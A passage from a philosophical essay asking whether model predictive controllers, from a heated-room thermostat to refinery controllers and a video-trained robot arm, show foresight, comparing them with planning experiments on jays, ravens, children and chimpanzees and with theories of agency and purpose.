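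The controller's formula for the room is closest to general knowledge. It gives a temperature for 7:00 today, but only in the way that someone can know the sun will set without picturing a sunset. Nobody can observe whether a bird pictures anything, so Suddendorf and Corballis propose behavioral conditions. The animal must act voluntarily to solve a future problem that isn't yet apparent. The experimenter must also rule out chance, instinct and the less flexible kinds of preparation.

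Much of the research concerns the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, which holds that only humans can act for a need they don't currently have. On this view, a well-fed squirrel that buries nuts isn't doing so because it expects to be hungry. An experimenter could test the hypothesis by letting an animal drink until it is no longer thirsty, then giving it a chance to secure a drink for a later situation that will make it thirsty. Suddendorf and Corballis suggest repeating such tests with other needs, including temperature.

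Raby and colleagues carried out a test of this kind in 2007 with western scrub jays, which hide food and retrieve it later. *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future* (Amodio, Brea and colleagues, 2021) describes the design. For six days, each jay spent the morning in one of two compartments. One always had food for the first two hours and the other never did, and the jay could eat freely for the rest of the day. On the sixth evening, for the first and only time, the jays could hide food in both compartments. The review *Time in mind* reports that the eight birds hid an average of 16.3 items in the compartment without breakfast and 5.4 in the other. In a second experiment, each compartment offered a different food in the mornings, and the jays preferred to hide each food in the compartment that had lacked it.

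Since the jays could hide food only once, they couldn't have learned from the results of hiding it. But they may have a built-in tendency to spread each kind of food widely, which would protect it from thieves. Amodio and colleagues express this idea as a weight for each place, which falls whenever the bird finds food there. A jay that hides the most food where the weight is highest will stock the compartment where it got no breakfast, even if it has no expectations about the next morning.

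To separate the two explanations, Amodio and colleagues gave Eurasian jays three compartments in rotation and alternated two foods, so that a bird preparing for the coming days and a bird evening out its stores would make opposite choices. The jays did neither, and a model in which each bird simply had its own taste in food received a probability of 0.997, compared with 0.0014 for the best model of future planning. The data were limited because only six birds reached the test, and one of them hid nothing and another hid one item. A second experiment with a simpler design also supported neither explanation. The review *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* reports that Canada jays did not show the scrub jays' preference for the place without breakfast, and that some findings in this area have failed to replicate.

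The heated-room controller passes a test of this form, since it heats at 5:00 for a requirement that begins at 7:00. It can also act against a more immediate need. Suppose the occupant sleeps best if the room is at 12 °C at 6:00 but still wants 20 °C at 7:00, and the cost function adds the squares of the differences between the actual and preferred temperatures at those two times. The controller sets the heater to about 0.65 at 5:00, which brings the room to 13.2 °C at 6:00 and 18.5 °C at 7:00. If the cost function included only the 6:00 temperature, the controller would set the heater to 0.5.

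We learn more when a jay passes the test than when the controller does, so the controller's success doesn't make the test worthless. An animal's wants arise largely from the present condition of its body. To act for a different want, it needs some way to represent that want and give it enough force to compete with its current ones. The controller doesn't have this difficulty, because an engineer entered its targets for 6:00 and 7:00 as two terms in a sum.

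Suddendorf and Corballis's additional conditions would also exclude the controller. They want experimenters to avoid behavior typical of the species and to look for success across different needs and settings, but this controller only heats one room. The same software could regulate a water tank, but only if an engineer gave it a new model and cost function. The test is still useful for studying animals, in which instinct, habit and current drives are the likely alternatives to foresight. It would be a poor definition of foresight, though, because a machine can prepare for a later need without having any needs itself.

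### Ravens and the value of a stone

Critics of the jay experiments suspected that birds that hide food might have evolved special skills for doing so. In *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, Kabadayi and Osvath (2017) therefore gave ravens tasks unrelated to hiding food, with delays of up to 17 hours. In one task, a raven used a stone of the right size to get food out of an apparatus. In the other, it traded a token to a person for food. After training the birds, the experimenters took the apparatus away, or the person left. An hour later, in a different place, each raven could choose from a tray holding the useful object and three useless ones. The apparatus or the person returned 15 minutes after that.

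In Kabadayi and Osvath's first experiment, the ravens chose the stone and used it in 79% of trials. They chose the token 143 times out of 144 and exchanged 78% of those tokens. With a 17-hour delay, they succeeded in 89% of trials with the stone and 96% with the token. In a third experiment, the tray also held a less attractive piece of food that they could eat at once. They still chose the useful object about 73% of the time, and every time in a fourth experiment, when they could use it without waiting.

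Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, showed that a learner with no ability to imagine the future could produce much the same pattern. His program stores a value for each action in each situation, and another for each object or situation in itself. When something valuable follows an object, the object's own value rises by

Δw = α(u′ + w′ − w)

where w is the object's value so far, u′ is the inborn value of whatever comes next, and w′ is the value that the next thing has acquired through learning. The learning rate, α, is 0.2, and the food has an inborn value of 6. If we ignore the small cost Lind attaches to each action, the apparatus gains 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 on the first successful trial, because food follows it. On the second trial the stone gains 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.24, because the apparatus follows it. With enough training, the stone becomes worth nearly as much as the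 food. The program then prefers it to a small treat with a value of 2, which looks like self-control.

Lind ran 500 simulated animals through each procedure. Like the real ravens, they did well in the first experiment, less well when the tray held a treat and almost perfectly when there was no delay. However, they did worse with the stone than the real ravens did. A simpler version of the program, which didn't store values for objects, failed altogether. Kabadayi and Osvath had argued that the ravens' success on their first choices ruled out habit. But the birds had already done 35 training trials with the token, which in Lind's simulation was enough to make it valuable before the first test.

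A fixed value for each object can't explain every result of this kind. In *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*, three of the four crows tested chose different objects depending on which apparatus they had seen an experimenter set up. An associative learner might still do this if it stored a separate value for each combination of object and apparatus.

Lind's program learns from experience but never calculates what would follow from a different choice, while the heated-room controller makes such calculations every hour but doesn't learn. An experimenter who saw only their choices could easily conclude that both plan. The ravens' success also doesn't show that they acted for a need they didn't have at the time. Suddendorf and Corballis had already raised this objection to a similar study of apes, which probably wanted the grapes on offer throughout. The ravens presumably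 wanted food all along too, so they may have been preparing for a future opportunity to satisfy a present desire.

### Preparing for two possible outcomes

In 2016 Redshaw and Suddendorf published a simpler test, which Turan-Küçük and Kibbe (2024) describe. An experimenter drops a ball into a tube shaped like an upside-down Y, and a child or great ape tries to catch it. The ball can come out of either exit, so the only sure way to catch it is to hold a hand under each. Two-year-olds and great apes tended to cover only one exit, while four-year-olds consistently covered both.

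In *Preparation for certain and uncertain future outcomes in young children*, Suddendorf, Watson and colleagues (2019) found that three-year-olds tended to cover both exits when something was certain to come out of each. They tended to cover only one when something would come out of just one exit and they couldn't tell which. The younger children's problem therefore wasn't simply the movement, and the results suggest that they had trouble with outcomes that exclude each other. But Turan-Küçük and Kibbe point out that preparing for two outcomes requires a child to represent possible actions as well as possible events, so a child who fails may still understand that the ball could go either way.

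The apes' failure is also open to question. *Comparing chimpanzees' preparatory responses to known and unknown future outcomes* (2018) warned against drawing conclusions from it without checking that the task was reliable. Engelmann et al. (2021) noted that the ball's path is undetermined when the subject has to prepare, like the result of a die that nobody has thrown. Human adults find this uncertainty harder to reason about than uncertainty about a die already thrown but hidden.

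Engelmann, Völter and colleagues (2023), in *Chimpanzees prepare for alternative possible outcomes*, ran a competitive version of the forked-tube test. Each of 15 chimpanzees had food on two platforms, and a person tried to steal some by dropping a stone down a tube to tip one platform over. The chimpanzees could prevent this by holding the platforms steady. They held both in 73% of trials when the tube was forked and the stone could hit either platform, compared with 49% when the tube was straight and the stone could hit only one. Engelmann and colleagues think it unlikely that the chimpanzees had learned to use two hands whenever they saw two exits, because they didn't improve during the test and often held both platforms even with the straight tube. They add that this explanation would also apply to every earlier study with a forked tube, including those in which children succeeded.

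Standard MPC would do badly at this task because it predicts only one future for each plan, which can mislead it when that prediction is an average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the exits are 10 cm to the left and right of center, and the ball is equally likely to come out of either. The ball's average position is the center, so a controller that minimized the distance to the forecast would wait in the middle and catch nothing, while the two-year-old with a hand under one exit catches half the balls.

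Scenario-based MPC was developed for problems like this. It considers several possible futures at once and gives each its own sequence of later actions, but it requires the same first action in all of them, because the controller has to act before it can find out which future it is in. In the heated room, suppose someone may open a window between 5:00 and 6:00, which would leave the room one degree colder at 6:00. Let u₀ be the heater setting at 5:00, a the setting at 6:00 if the window has stayed closed, and b the setting if someone has opened it. For the room to reach at least 20 °C by 7:00 in both cases, the settings must satisfy

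- 6.4u₀ + 8a ≥ 13.6 with the window closed
- 6.4u₀ + 8b ≥ 14.4 with the window open

With the window open, the room can reach 20 °C only if u₀ and b are both full power. The controller therefore sets the heater to 1 at 5:00 and plans 0.9 for 6:00 if the window has stayed closed and 1 if it hasn't. The room is warm in time either way. On mornings when the window stays closed, this precaution wastes 0.025 units of energy. The ordinary controller saves that energy but leaves the room slightly too cold when someone opens the window.

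The scenario-based controller does the equivalent of covering both exits. Its plan also allows for its own later response to new information, whereas the ordinary controller plans as if it would never measure again. The main drawback is the amount of computation. If two things can happen at every step, the number of possible futures doubles each time. A 12-step plan has 4,096 futures, and a 192-step plan, like the one in Ellis and Alanqar's thermostat, has about 6 × 10⁵⁷. Engineers usually let the futures branch only during the first few steps, or work with a random sample.

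Standard MPC's inability to prepare for alternatives is therefore a limit that engineers can remove. But an engineer has to list the scenarios for the controller, while the four-year-old works out from the shape of the tube that the ball could go either way.

### Whether numbered steps represent the future

More fundamentally, the controller may not represent the future at all. Hoerl and McCormack (2018), in *Thinking in and about time*, distinguish two ways of dealing with change. A temporal updating system keeps a model of only the present and revises it when new information arrives. A temporal reasoning system represents events as happening at different times, so a person can think about what came first and what is still to come. They argue that animals only update, that young children begin the same way, and that human adults do both.

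Part of the controller is clearly an updating system. A thermometer reading of 15 °C at 6:00 replaces the 5:00 reading of 10 °C, and the controller doesn't need to keep the earlier value. But it also calculates temperatures for future steps 1 to N, which seems to go beyond representing the present. Someone could object that these are only numbers in a list.

Nothing in the optimization makes the step numbers refer to time. Imagine water at 10 °C flowing along a pipe past two heaters. It is 0 °C outside the pipe, the water loses a fifth of its temperature on each stretch, and each heater adds up to 8 degrees. The same equations as before give the cheapest way to deliver water at 20 °C, and the settings are again 0.875 and 1. The step numbers now count places along the pipe, whereas in the bedroom they count hours because of how the controller uses them. It applies the first setting now, waits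 an hour, and then measures the temperature it had predicted for step 1. This timing is a good reason to say that the controller represents temperatures at later times.

However, the controller's representation of time is limited. At 5:00 the prediction for 7:00 is at step 2, and at 6:00 it is at step 1. A timer converts "7:00" into the right step, but the controller doesn't otherwise link the two predictions as being about the same moment, now an hour closer. If the room is too cold at 6:00, the controller can find that no plan will reach 20 °C by 7:00, but not that an earlier start would have worked. Suddendorf and Corballis's concept of time includes the understanding that the future eventually becomes the past, which the heated-room controller lacks.

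Engineers could add some of it, for example by storing old predictions to compare with later readings. The line between updating and reasoning may not be sharp. Hayman and Huebner (2019) argue that models of reinforcement learning suggest that even updating must have a minimal temporal structure. Lind's rule, for example, changes the value of one thing according to what comes next. If they are right, the controller's list of future temperatures gives it more temporal structure than a pure updating system, but far less than a person who can think about yesterday and next year.

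### What the controller leaves out

Other limits come from the assumptions in the controller's forecasts. Many controllers assume that any current disturbance will continue unchanged. Suppose again that at 6:00 the oven has made the room half a degree warmer than predicted. A controller that predicts another half-degree of unexplained warmth in the next hour sets the heater to about 0.89. If the cook turns the oven off at 6:00, the room reaches only 19.5 °C. A person would probably check how much longer the roast needed. But engineers can replace the assumption with a forecast, as Mozer and colleagues did for occupancy.

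The prediction horizon is also mostly a matter of engineering. People can think about tonight's dinner and then about retirement, while the controller looks ahead by the same number of steps every time. Engineers can make the horizon longer or let it vary, but they have little reason to do so for the heated room, because only about 2% of any stored heat would remain after 17 hours, the ravens' longest delay.

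How the controller treats its plans looks more like a difference in kind. A person who makes a plan usually intends to carry it out, whereas the controller discards most of each plan. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Bratman treats intentions as commitments. Someone who intends to catch the nine o'clock train will normally do so without reconsidering. She also uses the intention to decide other things, such as when to leave home, and rules out options that conflict with it, such as a meeting at a quarter past nine. Bratman thinks people need such commitments because they have limited time to deliberate and must coordinate with other people and with their own later actions.

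The controller's planned setting for 6:00 has none of these roles. If everything goes as predicted in the original example, the controller chooses full power at 6:00, but only because the new calculation gives the same answer. It may also depart from a plan when nothing unexpected has happened. Suppose the room is at 15 °C at 5:00 and must be at 16 °C or more at 7:00 and 22 °C or more at 8:00. With a two-hour horizon, the calculation at 5:00 doesn't include the 8:00 requirement, and the controller plans to set the heater to 0.8 at 6:00. The calculation at 6:00 does include it, so the controller chooses 0.9875 instead.

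Engineers can build in much of what is missing. Some controllers keep to a plan until the plant departs from its predicted course by more than a certain amount, and only then solve their problem again. When several controllers share a resource, each can send its plan to the others and be constrained to stay close to it. Two bedroom heaters on one small fuse could take turns this way. These arrangements save computation and allow coordination, which are the benefits Bratman attributes to commitment.

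Model predictive control has no equivalent of the idea that someone who abandons an intention for no reason has failed by her own standards. That may be a difference in kind, but it seems to concern agency more than foresight, since a traveler who reconsiders her route at every corner is still looking ahead.

The controller's limited set of variables is harder to dismiss as a minor difference. The heated-room controller predicts only temperature. Its predictions can't include a burst pipe or the occupant's decision to go away for a week unless an engineer has provided a variable for it. Scenario-based MPC doesn't solve this problem, because someone has to write the scenarios. Suddendorf and Corballis compare mental time travel to language because people can combine familiar elements into an unlimited number of possible futures. A person who smells smoke at 5:00 stops planning for a warm room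 at 7:00, even if she has never considered a fire before.

A larger model would cover more possibilities, but only those its engineers had thought of. Whether this is a difference in kind depends on whether a machine could extend the model itself. For example, if the bedroom were too cold every Tuesday because a cleaner opened the windows, the machine would have to detect the pattern and add a variable for the cleaner.

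## Whether the system must learn its own model

A controller that discovered the cleaner by itself would also avoid the common complaint that predictive controllers' foresight is not their own. Engineers supply a refinery controller's model, and the controller only runs it. Someone who considers this a serious objection might propose that a system's predictions are its own foresight only if it learned the model from its own experience.

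Requiring a system to learn its own model correctly rules out an ordinary timer, because the foresight belongs to the person who set it. A refinery controller may be only a more elaborate timer that replays what its engineers foresaw.

### Butlin's learning condition

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) defends a learning condition for agency. He starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's view that behavior is action only if the agent has learned to produce it in response to some feature of its surroundings. A bird that learns to peck at red pellets because they taste good meets this condition. A thermostat has an internal state that tracks low temperatures and turns on the heating, but it fails the condition because its maker installed that connection.

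Butlin thinks Dretske's condition is too broad. AlexNet, a 2012 neural network that labels photographs, also learned to respond to features of its inputs, but it doesn't pursue anything. Its label for one picture doesn't affect which picture comes next. Butlin therefore requires the learning to be sensitive to instrumental value, meaning it uses information about how outputs affect later inputs and works to increase some kind of feedback over a whole episode. A program that learns to play Atari games qualifies because it can learn moves that earn no points immediately but lead to positions from which it can score.

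Butlin ties goals to learning because an agent can succeed or fail, and something has to set the standard. Nothing a glacier does counts as a failure, but a heart can fail because natural selection preserved hearts that pumped blood. Butlin argues that learning from feedback can similarly set a standard for a whole system, since the system repeats actions because of what they contributed to later rewards.

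Butlin applies this to planning. R-Max, a learning algorithm from 2002, fills in one table with the state that follows each action and another with the reward in each state, then searches a fixed number of steps ahead for the best sequence of actions. Butlin considers a system that runs R-Max to be an agent, but not a system that plans with a model supplied by its programmer. He remarks that such planners "have little autonomy". His view seems to exclude the refinery controller.

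But this is a condition for agency, and it is a poor guide to whether a system has foresight. The Atari program meets it without predicting anything when it acts, since it only compares values it learned earlier. The argument about standards also seems unnecessary for predictions. If the controller forecasts 20 °C and the room reaches 17.9 °C, the forecast was wrong, wherever the model came from. Butlin notes that several theories of representation also appeal to history, so a critic could reply that the number 20 is about the room's temperature only because of how it came to be used. Fitting the model to the room's behavior seems to supply that history, whoever did the fitting.

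Dennett asked Dretske why learning should matter more than evolution or design. A simple answer is that plants and thermostats would otherwise count as agents, which Butlin concedes is unsatisfying. That answer would be even less useful here, because the status of such machines is in dispute. Butlin suggests that independence from the designers' knowledge might justify the learning requirement, and then grants the requirement for the sake of argument.

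### How a refinery gets its model

In engineering, system identification means fitting a model to measurements, such as those from a step test. Suppose the heated room has stood unheated at 0 °C, and an engineer runs a step test by turning the heater to full power and leaving it there. The hourly readings are 8, 14.4, 19.5 and 23.6 °C. The first reading gives the heater's strength, 8 degrees an hour. Each rise is 0.8 times the one before (8, 6.4, 5.12), which gives the fraction of heat that the room keeps each hour. Real readings contain noise, so a program searches for the coefficients that bring the model's predictions closest to all the readings.

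Dynamic matrix control, the method from Shell, can skip the last step and store the readings. In a linear plant, half the change in power produces half the response, and the effects of successive changes add up. In the original example, the room would cool from 10 °C to 6.4 °C by 7:00 without heating. Turning the heater up by 0.875 at 5:00 adds 0.875 × 14.4 = 12.6 degrees by 7:00, and turning it up by another 0.125 at 6:00 adds 1 degree, which brings the room to 20 °C.

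Engineers normally obtain the model before the controller starts work. Coulson, Lygeros and Dörfler (2018) write in *Data-Enabled Predictive Control* that obtaining an accurate model is often the slowest and most expensive part of designing a controller.

The engineers decide which valves to move, how long to wait and what form the model should take, but the model's coefficients come from testing the plant, and the engineers may not have known them beforehand. The controller also makes its own forecasts. When the composition of the crude oil changes, it predicts the effects of valve settings that no engineer has considered for that situation. A timer repeats a decision that somebody has already made, so the objection that a device is replaying someone else's foresight applies much more to a timer than to the controller.

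The refinery's model therefore comes from experience of the plant, but the engineers' software fitted it and the controller only received the result. The learning condition excludes the refinery only if it requires the controller to learn the model from its own experience.

### Refitting the model during operation

In adaptive MPC, the controller fits its own model. After each action, it compares the new measurement with its prediction and adjusts the model to reduce the error. The idea is fairly old. Coulson and colleagues cite a 1985 paper by Freedman and Bhatia on updating the coefficients of dynamic matrix control online.

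Suppose builders insulate the bedroom one afternoon, so that it now keeps nine-tenths of its heat each hour. At 5:00 the next morning the room is at 10 °C. The controller still has the old model, sets the heater to 0.875 and predicts 15 °C for 6:00, but the thermometer then reads 16 °C. Write the model as T_next = aT + bu. A simple updating rule divides the correction according to how strongly each coefficient affected the prediction:

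change in a = error × T/(T² + u²)

change in b = error × u/(T² + u²)

With an error of 1 degree, T = 10 and u = 0.875, the update raises a from 0.8 to 0.899 and b from 8 to 8.009. The controller now sets u to 0.70 for 6:00, and the room reaches 20 °C. With the old model, it would have set u to 0.9 and overheated the room to 21.6 °C.

This controller appears to meet Butlin's condition. Like R-Max, it learns the effects of its actions and uses that knowledge to choose a sequence of them. R-Max also learns which states bring reward, whereas engineers write the adaptive controller's cost function, but that difference concerns the controller's goals more than its predictions. If a system's foresight is its own only when it has learned its model, a refinery could acquire foresight by moving the fitting program from an engineer's laptop into the control cabinet and running it every hour instead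 of every few years. It's hard to believe that this change turns a machine that doesn't look ahead into one that does, because the prediction and search work as before.

The updating rule can also change the wrong parameter. A new heater that adds 9.1 degrees an hour would also have produced a reading of 16 °C. The rule would still have changed mainly a, and the room would have reached only 19.2 °C. More readings help only if they differ from one another. A room that stays at 20 °C on half power gives the same equation every hour, 20 = 20a + 0.5b. The true values, 0.8 and 8, satisfy it, but so do 0.9 and 4, so a controller that holds the temperature perfectly may never learn which pair is correct.

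In 1960 the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum proposed dual control to deal with this. A dual controller chooses each action partly to control the plant and partly to learn about it. Suppose the original, uninsulated room is at 20 °C at 5:00, it must be at 20 °C again at 7:00, and a new heater adds either 8 or 10 degrees an hour, with equal probability. An ordinary controller that saves energy leaves the heater off until 6:00. The room is then at 16 °C with either heater, so the controller must choose a setting without knowing which one is installed. A setting of 0.79 gives the smallest expected squared error, but it leaves the room either 0.9 degrees too cold or 0.7 too warm.

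A dual controller could run the heater at a tenth of full power from 5:00. At 6:00 the thermometer reads 16.8 °C with the weaker heater and 17 °C with the stronger one. The controller can use this reading to identify the heater and choose exactly the right setting, 0.82 for the weaker or 0.64 for the stronger. The experiment uses 0.02 units more energy than waiting would have used if the controller had been given the heater's strength in advance.

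Dual control adds to foresight because the controller's plan takes into account the information it will have later. Engineers rarely compute dual control exactly, since the plan has to cover every reading that might arrive and how the controller would update its model in response. But this addition to foresight doesn't require a model learned from experience. If an engineer gives the controller two possible models, it can plan an experiment to distinguish them before it has taken any readings.

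### Predicting from recordings

In data-enabled predictive control (DeePC), Coulson and colleagues use recordings of the plant's inputs and outputs instead of a fitted model. They combine these recordings to make predictions. The method relies on a theorem called the fundamental lemma, which applies when the plant is linear and controllable and the recorded inputs vary enough. Under these conditions, every possible trajectory of the plant over a given period is a weighted sum of segments of the recording.

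Three recorded mornings are enough for the heated room.

| Recording | Room at 5:00 | Power at 5:00 | Power at 6:00 | Room at 6:00 | Room at 7:00 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 °C | 0 | 0 | 8 °C | 6.4 °C |
| B | 10 °C | 1 | 0 | 16 °C | 12.8 °C |
| C | 10 °C | 0 | 1 | 8 °C | 14.4 °C |

The controller looks for weights that reproduce the present temperature, bring the room to 20 °C at 7:00 and use the least energy. The weights are −0.875 for A, 0.875 for B and 1 for C. With these weights, the sum of the power columns gives settings of 0.875 and 1, and the sum of the temperature columns gives 15 and 20 °C. This is the original plan, though the calculation doesn't use 0.8 or 8 as coefficients.

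Coulson and colleagues proved that DeePC and ordinary MPC choose identical actions when the plant is linear and the measurements are exact. They also tested a modified version of DeePC on a simulated quadcopter, a nonlinear plant with noisy sensors. It used 214 measurements taken over about 21 seconds of random commands. Over 30 repetitions of a simple maneuver, DeePC consistently did better on the control objective and spent less time outside the limits than MPC using a model fitted to the same kind of data.

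Engineers disagree about whether this method uses a model. *Fast-DeePC* (2026) calls it model-free, while Coulson and colleagues describe the matrix of recordings as a kind of predictive model. The test of changing what the controller stores supports Coulson and colleagues. Replacing the three recordings with ones from the better-insulated room lowers the setting at 5:00 to 0.54, which is right for that room.

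DeePC acts about as directly on experience as a controller can, but the experience does not have to be its own. Its predictions would be the same if the recordings came from an identical bedroom next door.

### A robot arm that learned from video

Engineers chose the variables in all these controllers. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Meta that learned even its variables. The researchers first trained a neural network on more than a million hours of internet video by hiding parts of each clip and having the network predict what was missing. The network predicted learned features instead of individual pixels, so it could ignore unpredictable details such as the position of every leaf on a tree. For a single camera image, the features form a list of about 360,000 numbers, compared with one number for the state of the heated room.

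Next, they trained a second network on less than 62 hours of recordings of people operating a robot arm by remote control. It predicts the features of the next image from the present features, the arm's position and an action. Someone supplies a picture of the desired result. The planner tries random actions in the model and scores each by the total difference between the predicted features and those of the goal picture. It then draws a new batch of actions around the best ones and repeats the process several times. The arm carries out only the first action, and the planner then plans again from a new picture, "as in receding horizon control".

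Assran and colleagues tested the system in two laboratories that had contributed no training data, with ten trials of each task in each laboratory. They compared it with Octo, a model that they had trained further to imitate recorded actions. The average success rates were as follows.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
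| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

In a comparison of planning speed, the arm took 16 seconds to choose each action and planned only one step ahead. For picking and placing, the experimenters supplied two pictures as intermediate goals, one of the arm grasping the object and one of the object near its destination, and the system switched between goals on a fixed schedule. The experimenters therefore provided much of the longer-range foresight. A refinery controller plans many more steps ahead without such help.

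A successor does not use the intermediate pictures. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained models on 15,022 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot, both real and simulated. Given a single picture of the final state, the largest model, with 8 billion parameters, succeeded in 67% of attempts at grasping, 50% at lifting and 27% at picking and placing. A model that acts on written instructions without this kind of search succeeded in 53% of attempts at picking and placing but never at lifting, though Zholus and colleagues warn that differences in training and instructions prevent a direct comparison.

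Their simulations show more clearly what looking further ahead requires. In one task, an appliance stood between the arm and its target, so moving straight toward the goal didn't work. Models trained to predict only two steps from their own earlier predictions did poorly, and the larger ones were often no better than the smaller ones. When models were trained on ten-step predictions, performance rose steadily with training computation, though the smallest models still left the arm stuck on the wrong side of the appliance.

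The people who build these systems acknowledge the resemblance to industrial control. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) says that earlier planners of this type use an MPC procedure, and cites a 1989 survey by process control researchers. Yann LeCun, who helped develop V-JEPA 2, has drawn the connection repeatedly. LeCun (2022) wrote that models predicting the results of actions had been standard in optimal control since the 1950s, under the name of model predictive control. That date is too early for the name, and probably for the receding horizon. In *World Models*, a lecture at Brown University, LeCun (2026) called such models "an old idea in optimal control" and advised AI researchers to abandon reinforcement learning in favor of MPC, except to adjust the model or the evaluation when a plan doesn't turn out as predicted. AMI, the company where he now works on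 these models, lists industrial process control among its intended applications.

LeCun defines a world model as a causal model that takes an observation of a system and an intervention on it and predicts the outcome. A refinery's model does that too, and engineers obtain it by intervening on the plant. LeCun also wants the model to predict in an abstract representation that leaves out unnecessary detail. A refinery model leaves out nearly everything, but engineers chose what to omit. V-JEPA 2 learned which features to keep.

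The arm can pursue goals that nobody wrote a variable for, such as a cup standing where the picture shows it, so it partly escapes the objection that a controller can predict only what its engineers listed. But it learned its model in much the same way as the refinery controller. Other people generated the data elsewhere, a program fitted the model, and the model stayed fixed while the system worked. If the arm drops a cup, its next plan starts from a new picture but uses the same model. A learning condition that excludes the refinery controller on these grounds would also exclude the arm.

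Butlin could probably accept the arm as an agent. He says that systems that have stopped learning can still be agents, and that a chatbot that had learned to predict replies could take instrumental actions if it also evaluated possible conversations and chose accordingly. The arm combines prediction and evaluation in this way, but so does a refinery controller with a fitted model and a cost function. Butlin might answer that the arm depends less on what its designers knew, since nobody can read its 300 million parameters the way an engineer reads a table of coefficients. That's true, but the refinery controller is still partly independent of what its designers knew.

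### Inherited models and borrowed maps

The learning condition is as hard to defend in some cases that it excludes. Experiments suggest that hunting dragonflies predict how their own turns will shift the image of their prey, and that they move their heads in advance to keep it in view. Dragonflies may learn some of this ability and inherit the rest. If one dragonfly inherited the whole mechanism and another learned an identical one, both would make the same predictions by the same process. It would be odd to say that only the second was looking ahead.

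Some inherited mechanisms clearly don't involve foresight. The scarlet gilia, a plant that Dretske discussed, changes the color of its flowers at the height of summer. Even if it had learned to do this, it would still have only one response to one signal. There would be a stronger case for foresight in an animal that was born with a map of its valley and used it to compare routes to water.

Butlin's own view of histories is stricter. He accepts that a perfect replica of an adult human, formed by chance in a swamp, would not immediately be an agent. Even if he is right about agency, the replica could see dark clouds and go back for an umbrella, and it would be strange to deny that it had looked ahead.

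People also plan with models they didn't make. A walker new to a range of hills sees on a map that the shorter path crosses a river where there is no bridge, so she takes the longer one. She has shown foresight, even though the mapmaker who surveyed the river knew nothing about her walk, just as the engineers who ran the step test knew nothing about the crude oil that would arrive at three in the morning.

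A defender of the learning condition could point out that the walker learned to read maps and would correct this one if she found a new bridge. Her ability to correct the map is the more important point, because an ordinary controller would keep using a wrong model indefinitely. But that ability is a separate matter from where the map came from. A walker who trusted every map completely would still plan her routes, though they would sometimes fail because the map was wrong.

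Rusanen, Lappi and colleagues (2021), in *Action control, forward models and expected rewards*, give a better account of what the walker and the refinery controller share. They ask how a system uses a model to control action, and set aside how it learns one. They argue that a planner with a model can estimate how successful untried options would be, and so can prepare for the future as well as learn from the past. The walker does this with a borrowed map, and the controller with coefficients supplied by its engineers. However, the walker chose her own destination, while the engineers also set the controller's target.

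## Whose purposes the controller serves

The occupant of the heated room asks for 20 °C at 7:00, and an engineer turns the request into a formula. The controller works toward 20 °C more reliably than either could by hand, but that reliability doesn't show that 20 °C is the controller's own goal. By 1917 philosophers were discussing whether devices such as thermostats and steam-engine governors act with a purpose, and the question came up again in the 1940s with weapons that steer toward their targets.

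### Purpose as feedback

An anti-aircraft shell takes several seconds to reach a plane, so gunners have to aim at where the plane will be by then. During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a machine that would calculate this position from the plane's track. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, this work led to a short essay that helped found cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines.

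*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) classified behavior only by an object's inputs and outputs, so that one scheme would cover both cats and torpedoes. Behavior is active if the object itself supplies the energy. Active behavior is purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event. Purposeful behavior is teleological if it is controlled by the remaining distance from the goal, which engineers call negative feedback. Teleological behavior is predictive if the object acts on an extrapolated future, as a cat does when it runs toward where the mouse is going to be, whereas an amoeba only follows whatever attracts it.

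Rosenblueth and colleagues thought that only some machines were purposeful. A clock serves its owner's purpose, but its hands don't move toward any particular final position. They called machines such as a torpedo that steers toward its target intrinsically purposeful. They also insisted that the torpedo's present error, not any future event, causes it to turn.

On this scheme the on-off thermostat already has a purpose, and the heated-room controller has a predictive one. If the controller carried out its whole two-hour plan without measuring again, it would resemble a snake that strikes at a frog too fast to correct the movement by sight. Rosenblueth and colleagues also ranked predictions by order. A cat chasing a mouse predicts only the mouse's path, whereas someone throwing a stone at a moving target must predict the paths of both the stone and the target. They thought that a rat or dog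 probably couldn't make predictions of the third or fourth order. The thermostat controller of Ellis and Alanqar forecasts the weather, the heat from people and appliances, and the room's temperature. If each forecast adds an order, the controller would rank above a dog, which suggests that the ranking measures how difficult a calculation is and has little to do with purpose.

Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, objected that the definitions were too broad. The essay he was criticizing counted any change in an object relative to its surroundings as behavior, so a motionless rock behaves whenever something moves past it. It also left "correlation" undefined, and many things are correlated in the ordinary sense. He pointed out that a torpedo tied to a ship by a rope would reach the ship too, and the rope would correct every deviation on the way. The scheme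 can exclude the torpedo if the ship pulls it in, because its energy then comes from outside and its behavior is passive, but it is harder to exclude a torpedo with a motor that winds in the rope.

In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that their critic objected to almost everything in their earlier paper, and they dismissed some of his objections as merely verbal. They mainly argued that science has to recognize purpose from the act itself, without speculating about what kind of thing performs it. *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes their example of a car that follows a man along a road to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to an analysis of the car's behavior if mechanical sensors and controls guided it instead of a human driver.

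Whether a driver or a controller steers a car at a man on the road makes very little difference to him, but it matters a great deal to the police. They will look for the driver in the first case and for whoever set the machine on him in the second. The analysis of the car's behavior is the same in both cases, so we can't use it to determine whose purpose the car was serving.

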